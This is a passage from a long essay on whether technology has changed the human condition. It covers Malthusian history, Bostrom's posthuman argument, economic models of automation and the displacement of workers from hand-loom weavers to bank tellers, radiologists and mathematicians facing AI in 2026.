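Population has also grown, from about 5 million people when farming began 10,000 years ago to 200 million in the year 1, a billion by 1835 and 6.6 billion when Bostrom wrote. He concluded that language, agriculture and perhaps the Industrial Revolution could each count as having significantly changed the human condition.

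### Clark and the Stone Age

The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, argues that until 1800 technology did almost nothing for the average person, whose living standards were no better than in 100,000 BCE. Life expectancy was the same, at 30 to 35 years. People had been taller in the Stone Age, which suggests better food and less disease in childhood. Hunter-gatherers also probably worked less than English labourers.

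Clark's explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote about population in 1798. It works like this:

1. A better technique, such as a new plough, raises income per person.
2. With higher incomes, more children survive and couples have more of them.
3. The population grows, so each person has less land and income per person falls.
4. Growth stops when deaths again match births, at about the old income.

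As long as technology improved slowly, the lasting result of an invention was more people at the same standard of living. After 1800, technology improved much faster and families in industrial countries began having fewer children, so incomes could keep rising.

Clark's account shows the risk of assuming that the human condition will stay unchanged because it has in the past. If he is right, living standards showed no lasting rise for about a thousand centuries. Someone applying Laplace's rule in 1800 would have put the chance of a lasting rise in the next century at 1 in 1,002. But the old system was coming to an end just as Malthus explained how it worked, and living standards rose because invention was no longer slow and birth rates were no longer high.

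Some historians reject Clark's claim. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Ian Morris (2022) calls the view that little happened before 1800 "dead wrong". Morris, whose estimates of energy and war-making Muehlhauser used, measures prosperity by the energy people capture. He cites an estimate by the geoscientist Earl Cook that daily energy use per person rose from about 2,000 kilocalories among early human ancestors to 230,000 in North America around 1970. Morris's own figures for the past 16,000 years are close to Cook's and show growth long before 1800, with some long reversals. By comparing excavated houses, he also estimates that prosperity in manufactured goods roughly tripled over the four to six thousand years before about 1500 CE. He points out that Malthus himself distinguished such goods from food, which was much harder to increase.

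Another rival estimate, by Angus Maddison, has output per person in western Europe rising from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark replies that such figures rest on the assumption that material life must have improved. But Clark's own main evidence, Angus Bylsma notes in a 2025 review, is a series of English wages with no upward trend until about 1800. The series supports Clark only if it is accurate and wages track living standards consistently over long periods, and both assumptions were already controversial when Clark's book came out.

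Clark and Morris disagree about houses and goods, but they mostly agree about diet and health, the parts of their dispute that concern the human condition itself. Morris accepts that both were typically no better in Columbus's day than in 4000 BCE. Some writers, including Holden Karnofsky, argue that the shift to farming lowered the average person's quality of life.

The case that technology leaves the human condition unchanged looks strongest for the thousands of years when technology changed slowly, and weakest for the last two centuries, which most resemble the present. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, estimates that human technological capability grew 12.5-fold between 3000 BCE and 1870, and 27-fold since. Karnofsky's *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)* devotes as many columns to the last 200 years as to everything before them, and he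 concludes that what history can teach has serious limits.

### What has stayed the same

The best argument that the human condition has not changed rests on how people experience life rather than on averages. Everyone still dies. People have much the same brains as when farming began, since 10,000 years is a short time for evolution. They fall in love, raise children, grieve and compete for status, and modern audiences can follow a Greek tragedy about jealousy without special training. Clark's *The Sixteen-Page Economic History of the World* (2022) compares a suburban American's pleasure in a first SUV with that of Samuel Pepys, a wealthy London official, in his first coach in 1668.

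Even the brain may have changed slightly. Clark found that the richest men in England between 1250 and 1800 left twice as many surviving children as the poorest. He suggests that this spread habits such as patience and hard work through the population, by culture and perhaps by genes. The genetic part is speculative and, if true, would be a change in temperament that no machine directly caused.

Happiness may be constant too. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people within a country are happier than poorer ones, but that a country's average happiness does not seem to rise as everyone gets richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. By Clark's figures, income per person in Japan rose nearly sevenfold between 1958 and 2004, while reported happiness fell slightly.

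One common explanation is that people judge their lives by comparison with those around them, so nobody moves up when everyone's income doubles. Another is that people get used to what they have. Clark favours the first, and suggests that easily contented people left fewer descendants. If either is right, the cause lies in how the mind works, and technology could transform people's circumstances without making them feel much better.

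Comparisons across countries suggest that past technologies have changed the human condition. *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), by the economist Basil Halperin, plots income per person against people's ratings of their own lives from zero to ten, and people in richer countries are more satisfied on average. They also live longer, lose fewer babies and trust their neighbours more. If happiness depended only on a person's rank within their own country, average satisfaction should be about the same everywhere.

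Halperin adds that this evidence is correlational. Rich countries may also be happier because of good government or social trust, which could have helped to make them rich. The Japanese figures have a different weakness, since "six" may not have meant the same thing to respondents in 1958 and 2004. Muehlhauser notes that researchers have mostly not tested whether such answers can be compared across cultures and long periods. He found no usable long-run data on happiness. People who now live in conditions like those before industrialisation report much lower satisfaction than most, but people in the past may have been used to their circumstances, and he was unsure which consideration mattered more.

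Happiness has probably risen since 1800, but by much less than income. Clark thinks people in 1800 were probably as happy as Americans are today, which goes well beyond the evidence. Even if he is right, an average of happiness would not reflect some of the largest gains, such as the survival of children who would once have died at three, because it includes only people who lived long enough to be surveyed.

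### Altman's prediction

Sam Altman, who heads a company trying to build superintelligence, has made the most prominent recent prediction that the human condition will stay largely the same. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the ways that matter most, and that people will still love their families, make art, play games and swim in lakes. He expects wild differences in other ways, including abundant intelligence and energy, and perhaps direct links between brains and computers. But he thinks people can adapt to almost anything, and cites how they found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution.

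In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive, since people did all those things in 1000 BCE and perhaps in 100,000 BCE. He also objected to the point about adapting, because nobody can adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live, and people have never before had to adapt to minds more capable than their own.

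Altman's prediction is easy to believe because these activities have already survived the arrival of farming, cities and factories. But it is much less reassuring when they can survive so much. People loved their families under slavery and dictatorship, so they could go on doing so in a world they no longer controlled.

### Could the human condition last indefinitely?

Altman's claim is about the 2030s. Bostrom took a much longer view and sorted the possible futures of humanity into extinction, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and a "posthuman condition". In his terms, a condition is posthuman if at least one of these is true:

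- the population exceeds a trillion;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
- a large share of people have mental abilities that exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations;
- most people have almost complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time;
- psychological suffering is rare;
- something else has changed as profoundly as any of these.

Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. It also sets a high threshold. By 2007, population had grown more than a thousandfold since the start of farming, but it was still under 1 percent of a trillion, and life expectancy was 67. Bostrom thinks this history changed the human condition significantly, but by this definition it did not end it.

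A 20-year-old has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. If that risk never rose with age, people would live for about a thousand years on average, so a life expectancy of 500 is more plausible than it sounds.

Bostrom thinks a plateau near the present level is unlikely. It would mean that humanity had just reached its final state, during the fastest change in its recorded history. A plateau somewhat higher up would still need something to stop development before the posthuman level. His case against that can be set out in steps:

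1. Civilisation survives and keeps developing technology.
2. The laws of physics permit a posthuman condition.
3. The technology it needs is not too difficult to develop, given unlimited time.
4. People will not give up that technology everywhere and forever.
5. So the human condition will eventually give way to a posthuman one.

The first step sets aside extinction and endless collapse, which Bostrom treats separately. The second step is fairly secure because no known physical law requires people to age or limits minds to human-level intelligence.

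On the third, Bostrom argues that a long series of hard but feasible steps would only cause delay. Stopping development for good would require a barrier that nobody could get past by trial and error or by testing one part at a time. Some systems may be complex enough to pose such a barrier, but it would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and AI, and he finds that improbable.

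In the fourth scenario, enough people would have to turn against the technology, every country and underground group would have to comply with a ban, and the ban would have to last tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it, for example through worldwide surveillance or mind control, might itself change human life enough to count as posthuman.

Bostrom calls the idea behind the third and fourth steps the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom grants that it would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop one but never did.

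How likely people are to develop a technology "eventually" depends on whether the chance holds up over time. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance each century that someone develops a given technology. The chance that nobody has done so after ten centuries is then 1 in 1,024. But suppose the chance starts at 50 percent and halves every century, because bans get stronger or interest fades. The chance that nobody ever develops it is then

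(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

or about 29 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show that unlimited time does not guarantee success. History is also a biased guide here, because lists of inventions leave out everything that people could have invented and never did.

A new technology may also leave people's lives unchanged because, as Bostrom himself points out, people may obtain a capability and not use it. A treatment for ageing would not raise life expectancy to 500 if most people refused it or could not afford it. Arendt had no doubt that scientists could one day remake human life, but she considered whether to do so a political question that neither scientists nor professional politicians should settle alone.

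Bostrom's argument is therefore good evidence against the claim that the human condition will never change, but it gives no date and is consistent with a plateau of a few centuries. If AI surpassed human intelligence, the third step would be easier to accept, since better researchers could solve harder problems. The effect on the fourth step is less clear, because the AI might also help a government enforce a ban.

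### Why each constant held

The features that have stayed the same did so for different reasons, and AI would affect those reasons differently.

Ageing, the limits of memory and attention, and the tendency to get used to good fortune all come from human biology. The steam engine left them unchanged because it could not alter cells or brains. Even medicine has mostly protected the body from infection and injury without redesigning it, because nobody has known enough biology to do more. An AI better than any human biologist might learn enough to change these traits, which would make them less secure. They would not end automatically, because trials in people would still take years and people could still decline the treatments.

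Humans have been the best reasoners because no other animal or invention could reason as well. A superintelligence would, by definition, reason better than humans, so past inventions, however many, are not evidence that humans would keep that position.

Love of family, friendship and play have roots in biology, but they also need people to be alive and free enough to spend time together. Greater machine intelligence does not directly remove either condition. If people survive and keep control of their lives, these parts of life could last as long as people want them, but they would depend on what the AI, or whoever directs it, allows if people lose control. Altman's prediction therefore depends on people staying in control, and his examples are not evidence that they will.

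People's dependence on one another could change more gradually. They have always needed other people for food, care and protection, because no tool could provide all of these without people to run it. Sufficiently capable machines could, and adults might then need machines more than one another, though babies would still depend on someone or something.

Of the items on Arendt's list, labour seemed the one technology was most likely to remove in her lifetime. She expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades, and feared a society of labourers with no labour left. Nearly seventy years later, most adults still work for a living.

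## Why did mechanisation leave people with work?

As Arendt expected, machines now do much of what factory workers did in 1958, but she didn't expect that most people would find other work. The coexistence pattern depends on this having happened many times, and economists can explain fairly precisely how it happens.

### The task model

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, not a set of jobs. A power loom, for example, took over throwing the shuttle across the threads, but someone still had to mend the threads that broke. Technology then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

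1. **Displacement.** A machine becomes cheaper than people at some tasks, and firms use it instead.
2. **Higher output.** Cheaper production lowers prices. Customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, and firms hire people for the tasks that machines still cannot do.
3. **Reinstatement.** New tasks appear in which people have an edge over machines, such as designing and repairing the machines.

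Whether workers gain on balance depends on the size of each effect. It is easiest to see from an identity:

`total pay = labour's share of income × total income`

Workers' total pay rises only if income grows by a larger factor than labour's share shrinks. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which people do 60 and machines 40, and labour's share is 60 percent. If a new machine takes over ten of the people's tasks, labour's share drops to 50 percent, and total pay falls unless income grows by at least 20 percent. If ten new tasks for people also appear, people do 60 of 110 tasks, and income has to grow by only 10 percent to keep total pay from falling. A machine barely cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore bad for workers, because it takes their tasks and adds little to income.

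Output per worker can also rise sharply without any rise in pay, because employers hire according to what one more worker would add. A nearly automatic mill produces a great deal per attendant, but a second attendant may add almost nothing.

Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, points out that the model tends to correct itself. Automation lowers wages, and cheap labour gives firms a reason to invent new tasks for people. But the model assumes that only people can do the new tasks at first.

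### Farms and new job titles

Farming shows how much of a workforce can move to other industries. It employed about 36 percent of British workers in 1801 and employs about 1 percent today. In the United States the share fell from about 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. When food got cheaper, people did not eat enough more to keep all those workers on farms, so most of the new jobs had to come from other industries, which grew as families had more money left over.

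Sometimes the workers left before the machines came. At the height of the 1793–1815 wars with France, the army and navy employed the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of Britain's male workforce. *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) describes how Bruno Caprettini, Hans-Joachim Voth and Alex Trew tested whether this led farmers to mechanise. Large warships needed deep water to anchor, so the navy recruited more heavily along coasts near deep water. They compared places equally close to the sea but at different distances from deep water, and counted the machines listed in newspaper advertisements for farm sales. Where the navy took more men, farmers had more labour-saving machines, such as threshers, but no more of the machines that needed extra labour, such as turnip cutters. In regions that mechanised more during the war, workers later moved out of farming faster.

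Threshing machines stayed in use after the men came home. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) notes that they eliminated the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who rioted between 1830 and 1832.

The best evidence for new tasks comes from American job titles. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles that people write on their census forms, and adds new ones every decade. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions to find when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The paper estimates that most American workers are now in specialities that have appeared since 1940.

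They also compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted patents that resembled workers' tasks as automation (for example, a wash-and-wear coat, which saved work for laundries) and patents that resembled what an occupation produced as augmentation (for example, a method of strengthening fingernails). New job titles appeared mainly where augmentation was common, and automation did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The results held when they used only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which suggests that the inventions caused the changes.

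Replacement jobs seem to have come from other inventions and from rising demand rather than from automation itself, and there is no guarantee that they will keep pace with it. Since 1980 automation appears to have reduced the demand for labour more than it did earlier, while augmentation has not raised it any more than before. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to settle this. They also found that much of the new work between 1940 and 1980 was middle-paid factory and office work, but that since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

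Many new job titles are only finer divisions of old work, such as electricians who specialise in solar panels. The study also could not measure new tasks that went straight to machines, because the census records only people's jobs. Its finding that people got a lot of new work therefore doesn't establish that new work must go to people.

### Spinners, weavers and Luddites

In Britain, the jobs that replaced those lost to mechanisation came late. The historian Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 8 percent of the population around 1770, or 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour early in the eighteenth century, but 300 hours with the machines of about 1795.

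Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including an official survey of parishes in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. The new spinning factories fell far short of replacing the lost jobs. In 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

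*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) explains that when spinning was mechanised, cheap yarn created a boom in hand-loom weaving, which absorbed many former spinners in the cotton districts. Economists at the time concluded that other machines would be just as painless, but they were generalising from one case and from the part of the country where it had gone best.

Power looms then took over weaving. Allen (2017) gives the numbers for cotton:

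| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none in commercial use | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |

A hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Around 1800 a week's income bought about 281 pounds of food, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By the early 1820s it bought 103 pounds.

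The power loom can hardly explain all of this, since weavers' earnings had more than halved by 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of weavers kept growing while their pay fell, so they were probably also underbidding one another. Most had few other jobs to go to. Some refused factory work even after it paid more than weaving at home. At home they had set their own hours and worked alongside their families. Those who took factory jobs lost that control, because factory owners controlled the whole working day.

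The Luddites began breaking machines in protest in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. Macmillan's *Zooming In* explains that they also wanted minimum wages and limits on the hiring of unapprenticed workers. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, so they had few legal ways to bargain. The government sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The National Archives' *Record revealed* reports that the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. Repression and an improving economy ended the main wave of attacks, but the worst hardship for most hand-loom weavers came later.

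### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after him and compared the growth of output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

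Other historians dispute the figures for the first period:

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen (2009) | 46 |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38 |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein's series | 12 |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18 |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 |

Clark's figures show no pause at all. Allen finds Clark's wage and output series unconvincing, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates. But Crafts disagrees with Allen about who gained. To calculate labour's share of national income, Allen compares pay with the prices of what workers bought. Crafts compares it with the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton goods, which became much cheaper. This is the right comparison for dividing up national income. Crafts finds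 that labour's share rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 59 percent in 1840, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 49 percent. According to Crafts, profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners.

Living standards still rose more slowly than output. Even by Crafts's figures, workers could buy only 27 percent more with their earnings in 1840 than in 1770, while output per worker rose by 44 percent. People also worked longer hours, so hourly pay probably did worse. Machines were only one cause. War and bad harvests raised food prices, and the population grew so fast that, by Crafts's estimate, the growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times.

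Crafts warns against using this period as a precedent for AI, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830. If AI raised productivity many times faster, British history would give optimists and pessimists alike a poor guide to how much workers might lose or how soon they would recover.

### Why wages eventually rose

Allen attributes the recovery to investment. New machinery raised the return on capital from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of their profit in more machinery and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new techniques, wages rose along with productivity.

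Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks and on workers' power. From the 1830s railways created new kinds of work, and factories later hired people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. Workers also gained the means to claim a share of the profits later in the century, when the vote spread and unions won the right to negotiate. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and employers had agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had quit a nearby factory.

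The timing suggests that politics did not start the rise in wages. Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. New tasks may have come early enough to start the rise, since the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. Political change better explains the rest of the settlement. Workers had to fight for laws to get young children out of the mills, shorten the working day and make it legal to strike, because higher wages alone did not bring these changes.

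Wages started rising steadily about two generations after the first spinning mills, and conditions took longer to improve. Many of the spinners and weavers who lost their livelihoods did not live to see these gains. The pattern of workers coexisting with machines therefore holds for the British population over a century, but not for many of the people who lived through the change.

### Why forecasts of mass unemployment failed

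In 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machines would need less and less human labour. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. In 1966 a commission set up by Congress concluded that weak spending in the economy, more than automation, was keeping people out of work. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969.

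The committee could see which tasks machines were taking over, but not which tasks people would do next. Autor and colleagues note that economists have often made the same mistake of treating the list of human tasks as fixed. The forecasters also overrated the machines. A 1960s computer could do a payroll because programmers could write down every rule, but it could not clean a hotel room or calm an angry customer.

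Schneider thinks economists rely too heavily on this episode. They cite the 1960s as evidence that technology does not cause lasting unemployment, and overlook the hand spinners. He grants that spinning was unusual, because it employed so many people and productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. But if the worry is that AI might be unusually powerful, unusual cases are the most relevant.

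### The condition behind the recoveries

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about machinery. In 1817 he wrote that no new machine entirely replaced human labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821, after weavers' pay had collapsed, he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing this view. He wrote in a letter that year that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

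Every recovery described here depended on the condition he identifies in his letter, that displaced people could move to tasks no machine could do, though often it was the next generation that moved. A loom could not learn to drive a train, so railways had to hire people as drivers.

An AI that learned new tasks as fast as people do would remove this condition. Most new work requires training, and each new solar electrician has to learn the trade from the beginning. Once one AI system had learned a task, its owner could make as many copies as there were computers to run them. New tasks would still appear, perhaps faster than ever, but they would no longer automatically go to people. Cheaper production would still raise demand, but firms could meet much of it with more machines.

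Labour's share of income would fall, with nothing to restore it. Workers could still gain for a time. If their share halved but total income tripled, their total pay would rise by half. But as their share approached zero, total income would have to grow without limit to keep their total pay level.

Today's models still fail at a good deal of ordinary office work, so the condition holds for now. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) accepts that machines able to improve themselves might end the supply of new human tasks, but he does not expect this soon. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who checked economic data for signs that such a takeover was near and found most of them far off. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical, so machines would also have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers.

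Nordhaus first published his tests in 2015, and economic data can show only what machines have already done. The argument about physical work is stronger, but it gives more reason to expect jobs to survive than to expect wages to hold up. If millions of office workers became hairdressers and carers, they could have plenty of work at falling wages, as the hand-loom weavers did, unless demand for those services grew as fast as the number of people offering them. The argument also assumes that robots will remain worse than people at physical work.

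Acemoglu and Johnson reply that firms and governments can choose the direction of technology, and could develop AI that gives people better information for solving problems instead of AI that replaces them. Kishtainy suggests doing this in education and health, where AI could help staff tailor lessons and treatments to each person, and so create a need for more staff. This seems realistic while AI is weaker than people at part of the work. Once AI could do the whole job, an employer would need some other reason to hire a person, such as a law, a customer's preference or comparative advantage.

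## What became of people in fields where a machine overtook them?

Machines have become better than people at the central skill of several fields, including chess, Go and, in 2026, much of mathematics. Each field is a small test of the coexistence pattern. People stayed in most of them, but for reasons that are easy to confuse. Some complemented the machine by doing useful work that it could not do. Others had an audience or customers who wanted a person. In some jobs, the law or the fear of being sued kept a person in the role.

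### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. For some years afterwards, people and computers working together played the strongest chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, in which these teams, known as centaurs, competed. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone.

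The economist Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that people who teamed up with chess computers usually ran several programs and decided which to trust when the programs disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement. Choosing between programs stopped helping once the programs became strong enough. It became useful again when programs that worked on quite different principles appeared, but by then another program made the choice.

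It is hard to say exactly when people stopped adding anything to a chess program's play. *AI in Chess* (2026), a compilation of other people's research, puts it at about 2014. But in February 2016 a mailing-list contributor, Tim, argued that people still had something to add in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think. Some strong correspondence players still believe this. Their wins are weak evidence, since a winner may have had more computing power or more patience than an opponent who also used a computer. A better test would be a long match between an expert with a program and a novice who plays whatever the same program recommends on the same hardware.

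Even if the later dates are right, the centaur period ended within a few decades of Deep Blue, once programs could also do the one task people had kept.

Human chess is nevertheless flourishing. *AI in Chess* gives the website Chess.com 250 million users, though that probably counts accounts, many of them idle. It puts the best program about 820 rating points above the best human. Under the usual rating formula, the human's expected score per game would be

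1 / (1 + 10^(820/400)) ≈ 0.009

or less than one point in a hundred games. The gap is approximate, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Yet spectators don't seem to mind that a phone could beat both players. They want to see what people can do under pressure.

Tournament organisers protect human competition by banning players from consulting computers during games. They lose little by doing so, because few spectators would watch a tournament with better moves and no people. But a bank or factory that banned superior machines would lose customers to competitors that used them.

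### Go

The Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved significantly after AlphaGo. Players adopted ideas from the machines, and these ideas also prompted them to find new moves of their own.

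Because the judge was a program, players who only imitated programs would also have scored better. This is probably not a serious flaw, since the program is much stronger than any human and the moves it prefers usually are better. A larger limitation is that the study compares human players with earlier human players, so their improvement doesn't show that they have anything to teach the machine.

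Professional Go has continued alongside AI, but Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, no longer saw the point of competing. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### Bank tellers

People who expect AI to leave jobs intact often cite cash machines. Econlife (2015) reports that the number of machines in the United States grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

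The economist James Bessen offered an explanation, which Conversable Economist (2015) summarises. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals, so a branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. Banks then opened more branches. By Bessen's figures, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together these changes nearly cancel out:

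(13/20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

The number of urban tellers fell by only about 7 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time helping customers with financial problems. According to the blog, many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the branch growth that saved tellers' jobs therefore came from legal changes unrelated to cash machines.

Fortune (2026) describes the number of bank tellers as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, which is most of a career. The number has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. More than 340,000 positions remain, but job advertisements have fallen by almost two-thirds, so the occupation will probably keep shrinking.

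Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline in bank teller jobs to the smartphone. Cash machines did part of a teller's work, but customers still needed a branch for the rest, and banks opened more branches because each was cheaper to run. Banking apps let customers avoid branches altogether. The timing fits this explanation, though the 2008 financial crisis and bank mergers also closed branches.

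The only strong reason for banks to keep tellers was that they complemented the machine. No law required banks to employ them, and most customers were happy to do without them. Oks opens with Vice President J. D. Vance's view that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. That was true of tellers for about thirty years, until a different invention came along.

### Radiologists

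In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton's ten years have passed, and figures from the writer Deena Mousa, quoted in Gans's *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, show the opposite of what he expected. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, more than 48 percent above its 2015 level. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that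 radiology employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

American consumer prices rose by roughly 35 percent over the same decade, so radiologists' pay rose by only about 10 percent in real terms. Their high pay also partly reflects scarcity, because training places limit the number of radiologists, but hospitals clearly still want more of them.

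This is partly because radiologists talk to patients and advise other doctors as well as reading scans. AI that does well on test images also often does worse on the varied images of a working hospital, and an ageing population needs more scans. In these respects radiologists complement the machine, much as tellers did when banks were opening branches.

A developer that retrains a medical model may need new approval from regulators, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover harm caused by AI. A hospital that let software diagnose patients alone would therefore take on a large legal risk, even if the software made fewer mistakes than its doctors.

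It is hard to tell how much each reason contributes, because both are present everywhere. Radiology also differs from chess because no machine has yet overtaken people at the whole job. Radiology's record is therefore good evidence against forecasts that treat one skill as an entire occupation, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything a radiologist does.

### Mathematicians in 2026

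Mathematicians had far less time to adjust than bank tellers did. Days before their main international congress in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao spoke there of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In September AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the first to be solved in about twenty years. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once.

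Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, woke to find many messages containing the same file. In it he recognised almost all the major open problems in his field, now solved. His account is in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that mathematicians began two days after the solutions were released. Contributors volunteered their gut feelings, so the collection cannot show how common each reaction was, but it does show what people first thought of doing.

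Many began trying to understand the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent that evening reading a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and she had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state one part clearly, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

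Others refused to use AI. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, condemned the October release. One member, Peter Scholze, has said he will not use AI at all. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Some people left or considered leaving. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported as early as the spring that mathematicians were moving from universities to AI companies. Ken Ono, who had made that move, told students at Berkeley in September that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry audience that interrupted almost every slide of his talk.

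Kevin Buzzard was translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check, but an Anthropic model finished the job first, he reported in *FLT*, a post on his blog, Xena. He still wrote in another post, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), that he woke up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. But he also knew a postdoctoral researcher who was considering leaving, and a doctoral student who wondered what the point was after ChatGPT immediately proved a step that had held up the student's research.

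The person who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude, described losing "a principal guiding light" but also seeing the dawn of something far greater across science (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What mathematicians still contribute

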